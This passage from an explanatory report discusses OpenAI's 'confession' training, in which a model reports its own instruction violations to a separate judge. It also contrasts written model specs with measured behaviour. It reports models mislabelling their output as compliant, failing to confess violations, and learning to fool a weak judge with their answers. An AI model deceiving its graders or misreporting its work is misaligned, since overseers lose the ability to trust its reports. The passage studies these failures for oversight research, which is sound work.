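- any uncertainties, ambiguities or "tough judgement calls" that came up

The third part of the confession, which covers uncertainties, is close to a list of silent assumptions. A separate reward model scores the confession on how fully it lists the goals, how accurate its assessment is and how well it covers uncertainties. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so admitting a fault doesn't lower that reward. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI researchers who compare this to an anonymous tip line that lets the model report itself and keep the reward it gained from the bad behaviour.

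In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but got the counts wrong, then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. Because this is a share of all cases, the share of violations that went unreported depends on how often the model broke instructions. It would be 8.8% if the model did so in half of all cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth.

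The 4.4% figure doesn't measure how complete or accurate the list of ambiguities is. A bad guess that fills a gap without breaking any instruction wouldn't count as a violation. OpenAI also found that almost all missed confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confessions may therefore be least reliable for gaps the model doesn't notice.

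The training rewards a well-supported account without requiring a record of what the model did. OpenAI reasons that the truth is usually easier to support than an invented story. In one experiment, the model learned to fool a weak judge with its answers, yet its confessions became more accurate, even though the judge of the confessions was equally weak. This is encouraging evidence about violations, but someone would still have to change an assumed fact and run the model again to find out whether a confessed assumption shaped the answer, as in the faithfulness tests described earlier.

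A model also confesses only after it answers, and only if someone asks, so a confession can help an overseer review a report or a program but can't prevent an irreversible action.

### Written rules and measured behaviour

Developers also publish rules about what a model should do when a request is incomplete. The emphasis of OpenAI's rules has changed. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a guideline from an earlier version of the spec: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." Under this guideline, models should normally disclose their assumptions and ask questions selectively.

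For agents, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) puts more weight on proceeding. It calls for them to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling the real-world effects of their actions. This is consistent with the earlier cost model, in which a wrong guess matters much less if the agent can undo it.

Instructions for a particular job can be more specific. SWE-Clar's prompt tells the agent to inspect the available files first, ask about decisions that affect its next step, and avoid both generic questionnaires and questions the client has already answered. It also warns that existing code's behavior doesn't prove what the client wants from the new software. KMed's instruction is more explicit about recording assumptions, perhaps because a medical chatbot often has to give some advice before the user replies.

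These documents set out policy, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes its contents as intended behaviour. Models may behave differently. In the tests described earlier, GPT-5.4 seldom asked about vague requests. That alone wouldn't break a rule that lets a model proceed on a stated assumption, but when GPT-5.4 worked as a research agent on very incomplete questions, it usually neither asked nor stated its assumptions.
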